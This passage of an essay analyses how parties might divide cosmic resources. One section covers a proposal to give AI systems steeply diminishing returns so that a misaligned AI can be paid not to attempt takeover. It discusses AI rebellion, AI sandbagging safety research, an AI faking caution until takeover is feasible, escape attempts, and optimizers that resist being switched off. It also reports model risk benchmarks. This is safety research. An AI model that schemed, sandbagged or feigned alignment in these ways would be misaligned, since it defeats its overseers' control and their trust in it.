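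The size of the universe can also make returns nearly linear. Suppose B's utility is the logarithm of the total number of star systems with wise beings, whoever settled them. If B's systems are the only ones, its second adds about 69 times as much utility as its hundredth. But if aliens have already filled a million systems elsewhere, its second adds only about 0.01 percent more than its hundredth, because B can change the total only slightly and the logarithm is almost a straight line over such a small range.

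This works only if B cares about the total. A party that wants to make a difference itself, or that cares about its own region, can't count what the aliens have done. B must also be very confident that the aliens exist. If B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that nobody else has settled anything, that possibility accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the expected utility of B's hundredth system, and B's returns diminish almost as fast as if it were certainly alone. The function 1 − e^(−aw) is an exception here too, because its returns diminish at the same rate over the next 100 systems whatever the total is.

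Linear agents might also end up with most of the resources. Forethought expects people with diminishing returns to prefer guaranteed resources near Earth and to trade away distant ones that aliens may already occupy. Suppose aliens are equally likely to hold all or none of a bundle of three distant galaxies. A linear agent values the bundle at 1.5 nearby galaxies, while an agent with square-root returns and no other resources values it at only 0.75. Both gain if the linear agent buys the bundle for one nearby galaxy.

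This is a claim about who would own the resources, not about how any particular rich person would value them. It also depends on the parties having time to trade before anyone divides the universe politically. And gambling can leave very few linear parties with anything to bargain with. Suppose 1,000 parties with linear returns and 1,000 with logarithmic returns each start with one galaxy. Ten times in a row, each can bet as much as it likes, with a 60 percent chance of doubling its stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. The linear parties bet everything every time, and about six of them survive, with 1,024 galaxies each. The logarithmic parties bet a fifth of what they have each time and together end up with about 1,480. The six or so surviving linear parties then own about 80 percent of all the galaxies. If all the linear parties had made the same bets, winning or losing together,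 there would be a 99.4 percent chance that none survived.

### A proposal to give AI systems diminishing returns

AI systems need not resemble people in any of these ways, and their developers may have some influence over how their returns diminish. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to have steeply diminishing returns to resources such as money and computing power. This is meant to protect against misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. Such an AI may rebel even when it will probably fail, if it has nothing to lose. Developers can change that by paying it and letting it spend the money on its own goals, after some vetting. How much they must pay to deter it from rebelling depends on how fast its returns diminish.

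Suppose an AI with linear returns thinks that it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and will otherwise end up with nothing. It would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating, even if it were certain that the humans would keep their promise. If it thought they were only 51 percent likely to keep it, it would want more than 98 percent.

Forethought instead suggests aiming for the utility function

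u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. Its running example has a = 0.01. Utility is 0 with no money, 0.63 with $100 and 0.99 with $500, and it never reaches 1. Successfully taking over the universe is therefore worth practically 1, and a 50 percent chance of it is worth 0.5.

Now suppose the humans offer x dollars and the AI thinks they are 51 percent likely to pay. The offer beats the takeover attempt if

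0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

Dividing by 0.51 and rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 1/51. Taking logarithms gives x > 100 × ln 51, or about 393.18, so $394 is enough. If p is the probability of payment and q the probability of a successful takeover, the general condition is

x > (1/a) × ln(p/(p − q))

The table applies this to an AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over.

| Chance that the humans pay | Offer needed if a = 0.01 | Offer needed if returns are linear |
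|---|---|---|
| 99% | $70 | 51% of the universe |
| 75% | $110 | 67% |
| 60% | $179 | 83% |
| 51% | $393 | 98% |
| 50.1% | $622 | 99.8% |
| 50% or less | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

If the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, $394 is worth about the same as a permanent wage of 10 cents a day. For a system that writes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, that wage is 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly 0.1 percent of what leading companies charged in 2026. Forethought recommends paying much more than the minimum, partly to leave a margin for error and partly because AI systems may deserve fair pay. Copies of an AI may not care about each other's money, so each copy should receive its own wage.

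Small payments could also persuade an AI to do useful work. An AI might deliberately do badly on safety research that would lower its chance of taking over from 50 to 49 percent. An AI that values resources linearly, and thinks it is 51 percent likely to be paid, would want nearly 2 percent of the universe to do the work well. The AI in the example would want $1.99.

The value of a doesn't have to be exact. If a is 0.000001, the AI's utility is almost linear over ordinary sums, and it is indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. The necessary payment is then $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be an affordable wage for a superintelligent worker. But if a is too high, the AI may prefer a theft of a few dollars that is nearly certain to succeed to a wage it is less certain to receive.

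If an AI's returns diminished only as fast as an ordinary person's, a modest payment would not be enough to dissuade it from rebelling. Suppose an AI with logarithmic returns has $100, which it keeps if its rebellion fails, and winning would bring it resources worth 10^30 dollars. It would give up an even chance of winning only for a guaranteed 10^16 dollars or more, because a large enough prize can outweigh almost any payment when utility has no upper limit. An AI with logarithmic returns would also accept riskier gambles as it became richer, while one with Forethought's utility function would accept the same gambles whether it had $1 or $1 million, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion.

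Constant absolute risk aversion is also more likely to survive reflection. Many risk-averse agents would turn down a favorable gamble once but accept it if they could repeat it enough times, or if many copies of them faced it together. Such an agent might reason its way toward choosing as if its utility were linear. But an agent with constant absolute risk aversion that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole series.

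Although money is only a means for most goals, Forethought expects that training an AI to be cautious with money would change its underlying goals. If a rational AI has linear returns to paperclips and knows that each extra dollar buys one more paperclip, it will also have linear returns to dollars. Training it to be cautious with dollars must therefore make it irrational, give it false beliefs or change what it wants. Forethought thinks the last is the most likely, because the first two would hurt the AI's performance elsewhere. In a bargain over 100 star systems, an AI successfully trained this way would be a satiable party that needed much less than one star system.

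### When the payments would fail

An AI that is certain to receive wages worth $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it were more than 99.97 percent sure of winning. However, no payment works if the AI thinks takeover is at least as likely to succeed as the payment is to arrive. Forethought accepts that this could be true of extremely powerful AI systems, but hopes that developers can first pay less powerful ones to reveal their goals and help align their successors.

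The AI also has to believe the offer. Developers control almost everything it sees, and they or their users may have made fake offers before. It might also doubt that anyone will honor a promise of payment after society has changed radically. Forethought proposes making real payments and building a public record of them, which costs little when the payments are small.

Some goals combine badly with this kind of caution. The utility function has an upper limit but no lower one, so very bad outcomes count enormously. Forethought describes an AI that wants blue paperclips, hates red ones, and would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with the same attitude to human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate.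 Forethought therefore advises against combining this utility function with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

Such an AI can slightly prefer to cooperate even when a successful takeover would make it safer. Forethought considers a 20 percent chance of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful takeover would prevent. If the AI rebels with a 50 percent chance of success, it reduces the risk to 10 percent. If it cooperates, the risk remains 20 percent, but it thinks it has a 51 percent chance of receiving $394 and making 394 blue paperclips to offset some of the red ones. The chance of the disaster occurring without any offset is then 9.8 percent, slightly below the 10 percent risk from rebelling.

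The proposal also fails if training doesn't make the AI cautious. An AI that already has ambitious goals and understands how its developers train it might pretend to be cautious until it has a real chance of taking over. Forethought hopes to instill caution before an AI can pretend in this way, because caution about resources seems simple and quick to learn.

### How current language models choose

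Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered language models an even chance of two payoffs, one 50 percent below the average payoff and one 50 percent above it. The average ranged from $10 to $10 million. The researchers looked for the guaranteed amount that each model treated as equally good. The table shows how far that amount was below the average payoff, alongside the theoretical values for three utility functions, assuming no initial wealth.

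| | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 4% or less either way | 4% or less either way |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Square-root returns | 7% | 7% |
| Logarithmic returns | 13% | 13% |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | 1% | 50% |

The four most capable models became more cautious as the stakes rose, as Holt and Laury's participants did. But even at $10 million they were far less cautious than an AI with Forethought's utility function, which would accept only $69 more than the lower payoff of $5 million. Gemini and Opus behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic returns, and an AI with logarithmic returns would not be cheap to pay off.

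Such tests may not reveal a model's preferences. When Mikaelson and colleagues offered successive OpenAI models an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 guaranteed tokens. The figure was 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral in this test. The older models were also closer to neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the options together. The researchers infer that newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff and choose the larger number. A model that does this could appear risk-neutral without having linear returns to anything.

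The models' choices also depended on context. Kimi K3 considered the same gamble as good as 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself, but only 7.8 when choosing for a human. When the prompt said that tokens would determine a user's money, an AI's computing power or how strongly developers steered an AI toward helpful behavior, eight of the nine models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, changed their choices, nearly always toward caution. The researchers tested only even odds, so the results are little evidence of how models would treat gambles with a small chance of success, such as an AI's attempt to take over.

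Training choices seem to explain some of the differences. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its willingness to take risks by 2 to 8 percent. The trend toward risk neutrality among newer OpenAI models is consistent with this finding, because companies train their models differently. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

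### Training on small prizes and testing on enormous ones

Developers can train an AI on small gambles, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world, so its caution has to extend to stakes far larger than any it has seen. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, introduced a test of this called RiskAverseOOD. They trained models to follow Forethought's utility function on gambles with prizes up to $100, then tested them on prizes so large that the range covered 98 orders of magnitude. They instructed the models to think of the largest sums as standing for correspondingly vast resources.

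Each test question included a cautious option, labeled "Cooperate", with a relatively high chance of a modest payoff, and another option with a lower chance of a vastly larger payoff. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the cautious option at the highest stakes.

| Method | How it works | Cautious choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate worked answers | 70% |
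| Tie training | The same, but with some questions whose best options are exactly tied | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the cautious one | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal activity while it answers | 39% |

Similar effects appeared in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from two other families. A separate model trained to score reasoning ranked cautious reasoning above reckless or timid alternatives 99.6 percent of the time, though ranking answers is easier than producing them.

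Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods aren't consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard. Even with the best method, the model chose something else 30 percent of the time. If each of those choices were a rebellion and the choices were independent, a model with ten opportunities would have a 97 percent chance of rebelling at least once. The prizes were also imaginary, and the tests can't show what a model would do if it were hiding ambitious goals.

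The improvement may also depend partly on the format of the questions. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, applied the three training methods to newer models and then changed the format, for instance by having the models choose through a software tool or by replacing percentages with words such as "likely". The rate of correct choices by two Qwen models fell to between 46 and 57 percent. When the researchers removed the list of options and asked how to allocate a budget, models trained with these methods often repeated the form of their training answers and put the whole budget on the gamble.

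Dhoot and colleagues tried an alternative called character training. They wrote a description of a cautious agent, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained each model to behave as it would if given that description. The training questions never used the test's format. They trained twelve versions of each of two Qwen models, and the best version of each chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time on the changed formats. Because these were the best versions, the figures overstate how well the method typically works. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every question where the options were nearly equal in value.

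Describing the model as a certain kind of agent worked better than giving it rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually didn't help. General knowledge scores hardly changed. But all four models became more likely to say they preferred immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended. The models had at most 31 billion parameters, so a much larger system might respond differently.

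### Objections to making AI cautious

In an online discussion of the proposal, one reader argued that risk-neutral AI might be safer in one respect, because it would be more likely to attempt a takeover early, while its chances were poor. A failed attempt would alarm people more than an AI that confessed in return for payment. Thornley replied that developers would have to accept a real chance that the attempt succeeded. Many attempts would also leave ambiguous evidence, because a caught AI could invent an innocent explanation. He added that risk-averse AI could also be paid to do safety research. The reader still thought a failed takeover would be much stronger evidence, but said he would probably choose risk-averse AI if developers could reliably produce it.

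He was more doubtful that they could. He saw little reason to expect an AI's caution to carry over to a real takeover if the AI is badly misaligned despite its training. An AI might also become too cautious to accept deals, since revealing its true goals is risky. Thornley agreed that nobody can be confident that caution would carry over. He regards caution as a failsafe in case efforts to give AI good goals fail.

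Another objection is that humans can't check some of the AI's work. If developers pay for a safety plan only when they like it, an AI that mainly wants the money will write whatever pleases them. Thornley suggested paying a basic wage for following instructions, whether or not the developers adopt the plan, and adding a bonus years later once they can judge the work. If the AI discounts money by 10 percent a year and thinks payment is 51 percent likely, a bonus of about $633 after five years is worth the same as the $394 in the original example. This gives the AI a reason to do good work, but only if it expects the developers to survive, recognize good work and pay as promised.

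Outsiders could also try to influence the AI. A larger bribe would not help them much, because the AI cares far more about an offer's credibility than its size. Threats are harder to deal with. One reader imagined an adversary threatening to launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth unless the AI helped. Thornley replied that developers can watch the AI more closely than an adversary can, and could offer it extra pay for reporting threats. He also suggested that developers could threaten to make a few red paperclips themselves if the AI helped an adversary, but he was unsure whether they would find this ethically acceptable.

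The same reader pointed out that the AI would depend on its developers indefinitely. Each year there would be some chance that they stopped paying it or took its money, and over enough years these risks could add up to more than the risk of a single escape attempt. Thornley replied that an AI with a = 0.01 cares about little beyond gaining roughly another $400. At $10 a day, it could earn that in 40 days, so a small yearly risk of losing its wages would hardly matter to it, while a failed escape could cost it that $400.

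## What each party does inside its own share

Dividing the star systems determines which ones A controls. Whether A gets what it values from them also depends on the specification A gives its optimizer, because edge instantiation can still occur inside A's share.

### How one omission spreads through a share

Suppose A values novelty as well as bliss. It wants its beings to keep having new experiences, and it sees no value in one perfect moment repeated forever. But bliss is easier to measure, so A includes only bliss in the specification it gives its optimizer.

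Once the parties have divided the systems, B runs its own 50 and has no interest in the others, so A's optimizer can rank every possible use of A's systems by bliss alone. Novelty takes energy, since new experiences require varied surroundings and minds that remember what they have already done. The optimizer can therefore get slightly more bliss from any design by removing some of its novelty, and it continues until none is left. Because the systems are all alike, the same design scores highest in each, and A ends up with 50 systems of identical minds reliving the same moment.

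A may not notice the problem at first. Suppose each system has 100 units of energy, of which the first settlers use 40 for bliss and 40 for novelty, leaving 20 idle. A values each system at √(b × n), where b is the energy used for bliss and n is the energy used for novelty.

| Stage | Bliss (the optimizer's score) | Novelty | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First settlement | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Idle energy goes to bliss | 60 | 40 | 49 |
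| Half the novelty is gone | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Three quarters of it is gone | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| All of it is gone | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first change is a real improvement, so early tests of the optimizer would reassure A. Arbital calls this a context change problem. Hibbard's smile-maximizing AI might likewise make people happy until it had the technology to build tiny smiley faces.

Adding rules as problems appear may not help much. In another of Arbital's examples, a workshop's owner tells an AI to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop because its utility rises with the amount of water. If the owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. If the owner makes four buckets worth as much as 4,000, the AI may keep pouring to raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. If the owner asks only for a plan with a 99.9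 percent chance of success, flooding the workshop still qualifies. Similarly, if A requires that no two of its minds be identical, the optimizer might make minds that differ only in their serial numbers.

The argument assumes that the optimizer's choices don't depend on what its owner meant, and that the owner's values are too complex to write out in full. If A valued only bliss and had defined it correctly, 50 systems of identical blissful minds would be a success. Some of the outer shells in Nardo's stratified utopia are extreme by design. One might hold vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria, and the outermost might hold no minds at all. B might therefore be unable to tell from A's territory whether A had made a mistake.

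### The omitted-attribute model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an early formal model of this problem. In the model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and limited resources keep them from all rising forever. The person gives a robot a proxy, a utility function that includes only some of the attributes. If the robot's changes converge on a state that maximizes the proxy, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. The proof generalizes the reasoning about novelty. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and get a higher proxy score.

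Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a company that ranks posts for its users. The company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Its utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the company's utility over time, it rose at first, leveled off and then fell quickly. Utility eventually fell whichever two attributes the proxy included.

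They also proved that the person's utility can fall without limit under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition is plausible when each attribute matters less, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it there already is.

Neth's later paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the first of these conditions is too weak to explain actual harm, because an attribute's minimum may limit the damage. In one example, a state's value is the sum of its happiness x and its beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. Maximizing happiness alone produces a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, which is worse than a starting state with 3 of each but better than one with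 2 of each. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can still do harm under such a function.

Neth proposes a simpler test for whether maximizing a proxy eventually leaves the owner worse off than at the start. It does if some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. A's settlement meets this test, because each system starts with a value of 40 and is worth nothing without novelty. But if A valued the sum of bliss and novelty, the same optimizer would raise each system's value from 80 to 100. How much an omission harms the owner therefore depends on whether more of the features the specification names can make up for those it leaves out.

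Neth also compares the features to parties bargaining over fixed resources, and the proxy to the deal they would reach if only some of them took part. In these terms, A's own values are a bargain between bliss and novelty, and its specification is the result when only bliss is represented.

These theorems describe the long run and don't predict how soon the harm begins. There is some evidence of the same pattern in real AI systems. Neth cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who saw similar curves when they trained AI systems on a simplified model of reward. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable agents often achieved "higher proxy reward and lower true reward" than less capable ones.

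An owner can limit the damage by keeping some control after the division. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, any improvement on a suitable proxy is also an improvement for the person. The person can also update the proxy regularly, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most to her. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to respond. Combining the two methods can lead to the best possible state.

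Neth objects that these solutions require the owner to measure the features it left out because they were hard to measure. Using several proxies doesn't solve this, since all of them may miss the same feature. Stopping the optimizer when things start getting worse is less demanding, but the owner must notice the decline in time, and the optimizer must allow itself to be switched off. If A sends probes with fixed goals to 50 distant systems, it may lose both safeguards.

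### One optimizer or ten

Dividing resources among several optimizers can keep one mistake from ruining everything. Suppose each specification has a 70 percent chance of being right, and a territory run on a wrong one is worth nothing to its owner. If a single optimizer controls everything, the fraction that goes well is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.7, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46.

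Suppose ten owners have equal shares, each with its own optimizer, and the specifications are right or wrong independently. The average fraction of shares that go well by their owners' standards is still 0.7, but the standard deviation falls to √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. Errors shared across the specifications would remove this benefit.

| | One optimizer | Ten equal shares |
|---|---|---|
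| Average fraction that goes well | 70% | 70% |
| Standard deviation | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Chance that everything fails | 30% | 0.0006% |
| Chance that at least half goes well | 70% | 95% |
| Chance that everything goes well | 70% | 3% |

However, each owner still holds only a tenth of the resources. One owner, A, has a 30 percent chance of getting nothing and can expect only 7 percent of what it would get from a perfect use of all the resources. The other nine shares don't compensate A if A doesn't care about their owners' values. The smaller spread mostly benefits someone who cares about all ten kinds of success, such as a person who isn't sure which of the ten value systems is right.

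A could get some of this benefit by dividing its own share among ten optimizers with independently written specifications. With linear returns, A would gain nothing, because the average stays the same. With square-root returns, its expected utility would rise from 70 to 83 percent of the most its share could provide.

### What a blend protects

A blend protects what A forgot only if B asked for it. If B names only wisdom in its specification, the optimizer still removes novelty, now from all 100 systems instead of 50. If B also names novelty, perhaps because it thinks a wise life should be full of discovery, A gets some protection. But the optimizer will supply novelty according to B's wishes, and B may want less of it than A does.

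Suppose both parties value novelty, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of remembering to name it. After a division, novelty survives in 70 percent of the systems on average. Under a blend, it survives everywhere unless both forget, so it has a 91 percent chance of surviving. If only A values novelty, B has no reason to name it, so novelty has a 70 percent chance of surviving, either in A's share after a division or everywhere under a blend.

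Harmful additions have the opposite effect. Suppose each party has a 30 percent chance of including something that ruins a society by both parties' values, such as a mistaken definition of wisdom that makes everyone miserable. A division confines each mistake to one half, so on average 70 percent of the systems avoid ruin. In a blend, a mistake by either party ruins every system, so the chance of avoiding ruin is only 49 percent.

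A feature that nobody names as a goal can also survive because it is useful for something else. If minds need new experiences to become wise, an optimizer for wisdom will provide some, but probably fewer than an optimizer for novelty itself. In Forethought's comparison, someone who wants to own as many books as possible will end up with far more than someone who buys books to be well read.

### Caring about what happens next door

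The calculations so far mostly assume that each party is indifferent to what happens in the other's share, but many people would care. Nardo proposes a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle", that nobody should look at the best future and mourn the loss of something. A party could have everything it wants in its own share and still mourn what happens in another party's.

One reader of Nardo's essay objected to giving most of the universe's computing power to values that can be satisfied without any beings who can be well or badly off. He expected many people to want happy beings there instead. To someone with this concern, a neighbor's share can look wasted even if the neighbor uses it exactly as they wanted. Suffering in that share would be more serious, because it would make the share worse than empty.

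Suppose B wants wisdom but also cares about suffering wherever it occurs. A's optimizer uses learning algorithms that contain what Tomasik calls "suffering subroutines", parts of a program that suffer. A's specification includes bliss but not this suffering. A painless algorithm would produce 4 percent less bliss, the same loss to A as giving up 2 of its 50 systems. B would give up as many as 15 of its systems to end the suffering.

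Both gain if B gives A between about 2 and 15 systems in return for A using the painless algorithm. If the equal division stands without a further deal, the Nash solution is a transfer of about 8.5 systems. A then has 58.5 systems and gets the equivalent of 56 from them, compared with 50 before. B has 41.5 left, but it prefers this to 50 systems with suffering in A's share, which it valued at 35.

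Tomasik compares the suffering to pollution, and the deal to reduce it to the bargains between polluters and their neighbors that the economist Ronald Coase described. In Tomasik's version, people whose main aim is to reduce suffering give up stars and planets they would otherwise have controlled. He offers a similar bargain himself. Despite serious reservations about space colonization, he is willing to let others pursue it, and he hopes they will maintain safeguards against suffering in return.

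The initial rules determine which party must give up systems to get the algorithm it prefers. If the division had required B's consent for painful algorithms, A would have used the painless one and B would have kept all 50 of its systems. A would not have traded for an exemption, because B would have wanted at least 15 systems for it and it was worth only about 2 to A. B therefore has good reason to raise the issue before the division, though A may demand something in return for accepting the rule.

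The change can be partial. Tomasik imagines a company that trains robots with a very effective but painful algorithm. Protesters want to ban it, and the legislature eventually allows it only when the company shows an ethics committee a clear need. This eliminates much of the suffering while still allowing the most important uses. Forethought similarly expects that a minority who care about digital beings could greatly improve those beings' welfare, even if most people care little about it, as long as the improvements are cheap.

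### When payments fail

No compensation can leave both sides better off if the change hurts the owner more than it helps the neighbor. If the painless algorithm reduced A's bliss by 40 percent, A would need more than 33 extra systems to make up the loss, and B would give up at most 15. Offering star systems also fails if the owner is satiable and already has all it wants.

When several parties object to the suffering, each may try to free-ride on what the others give up to prevent it. Some may refuse on principle to give up resources to stop something they think nobody has a right to do. Tomasik's doubts about monitoring distant galaxies and preserving goals over time also apply. B can see from far away that A has taken the extra systems, but not which algorithm A runs in them. Tomasik notes that such trades depend on reliable ways of making and keeping agreements, which may not exist if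 one faction already controls everything and faces no opposition.

Payments also create an incentive to make threats. Suppose the painless algorithm had been the better one for A. A could still threaten to use the painful one, and B would give up up to 15 systems to prevent it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about how animals are treated and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whatever Bob decides, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, both parties can agree that the deal has made the world no worse.

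Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage. For example, suppose 1 percent of all resources go to carrying out threats, and each unit used this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit elsewhere does good. The harm then slightly outweighs the good from the remaining 99 percent. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. It has not studied the problem in depth and notes that little public writing exists, partly because drawing attention to threats can make them more likely. It is also unsure whether all the parties could accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

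A general law against causing suffering would remove the need for payments wherever someone could enforce it. But whoever can enforce that law inside every share can enforce other laws there too. Forethought warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. If most people found A's blissful beings degrading, the institution that prevented the suffering B objects to could also prevent A from using its share to create those beings.

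### Utopias that are hateful to each other

Side payments work best when the neighbor objects to something the owner can change without giving up much. They are harder to arrange when the neighbor objects to the whole purpose of the share. A reader of Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* argued that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative". One person might see the natural world as a place of horrific suffering, while another sees life in an environment managed entirely by AI as a kind of torture. The reader concluded that these two can't compromise, and that this is the real difficulty in dividing up the universe.

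Nardo replied that the essay's claim is about the values people actually hold and could be false for other values. People who see nature as a place of suffering, such as Tomasik, usually care about total suffering over the long term, so they would care far more about the vast resources in distant galaxies than about Earth. Nardo conceded that there is no good answer for someone whose only wish is that no suffering exist on Earth, but thought such values were rare.

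The reader was not convinced. He argued that somebody loses in any given future, because some people think nature is valuable in itself while others, such as Brian Tomasik, object to the suffering of wild animals. He also expected people's moral intuitions to diverge much more once they had nearly unlimited power.

Nardo's reply works for a dispute over Earth, because a person who cares about total suffering could accept wild nature on one planet in return for influence over billions of others. It works less well for distant galaxies, because she also cares about suffering in the galaxies her opponents control, however far away they are.

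Suppose each party values a system run by its own values at 1 and a system run by the other's at −d, where d measures how strongly it objects to the other's share. An equal division of 100 systems is then worth 50 − 50d to each party, and a coin toss for all 100 has the same expected value. If every system instead held a hybrid good worth h to each party, each would get 100h. The table shows how large h must be for blending to be better than dividing.

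| d | Equal division | The blend is better if h is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is why malaria nets could be a good compromise for Jane, whose two moral theories opposed each other's projects. If d is above 1, an equal division is worse for both than leaving all 100 systems empty. At d = 1.5, for example, the division is worth −25 to each, while an empty universe is worth 0. Such people can still compromise, contrary to what the reader said. They could agree on any hybrid that both find slightly good. They could also agree to settle nothing, but they would have to trust each other not to start settling later.

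Nardo also suggests "firewalls" that would keep information about the outer shells from reaching the inner ones. People near Earth could then find meaning in ordinary life without knowing how strange the rest of the universe had become. This would help those who are upset by knowing about the other shells, but not those who care about what happens there whether they know about it or not.

Hiding the outer shells also creates a problem for people in the inner shells. By most standards of welfare, their lives would be worse than those of people farther out, and the firewall would prevent them from finding out. Nardo considers this unjust and suggests moving them to an outer shell when they die, if they would want this on reflection, but not reviving anyone who believes that death should be final.
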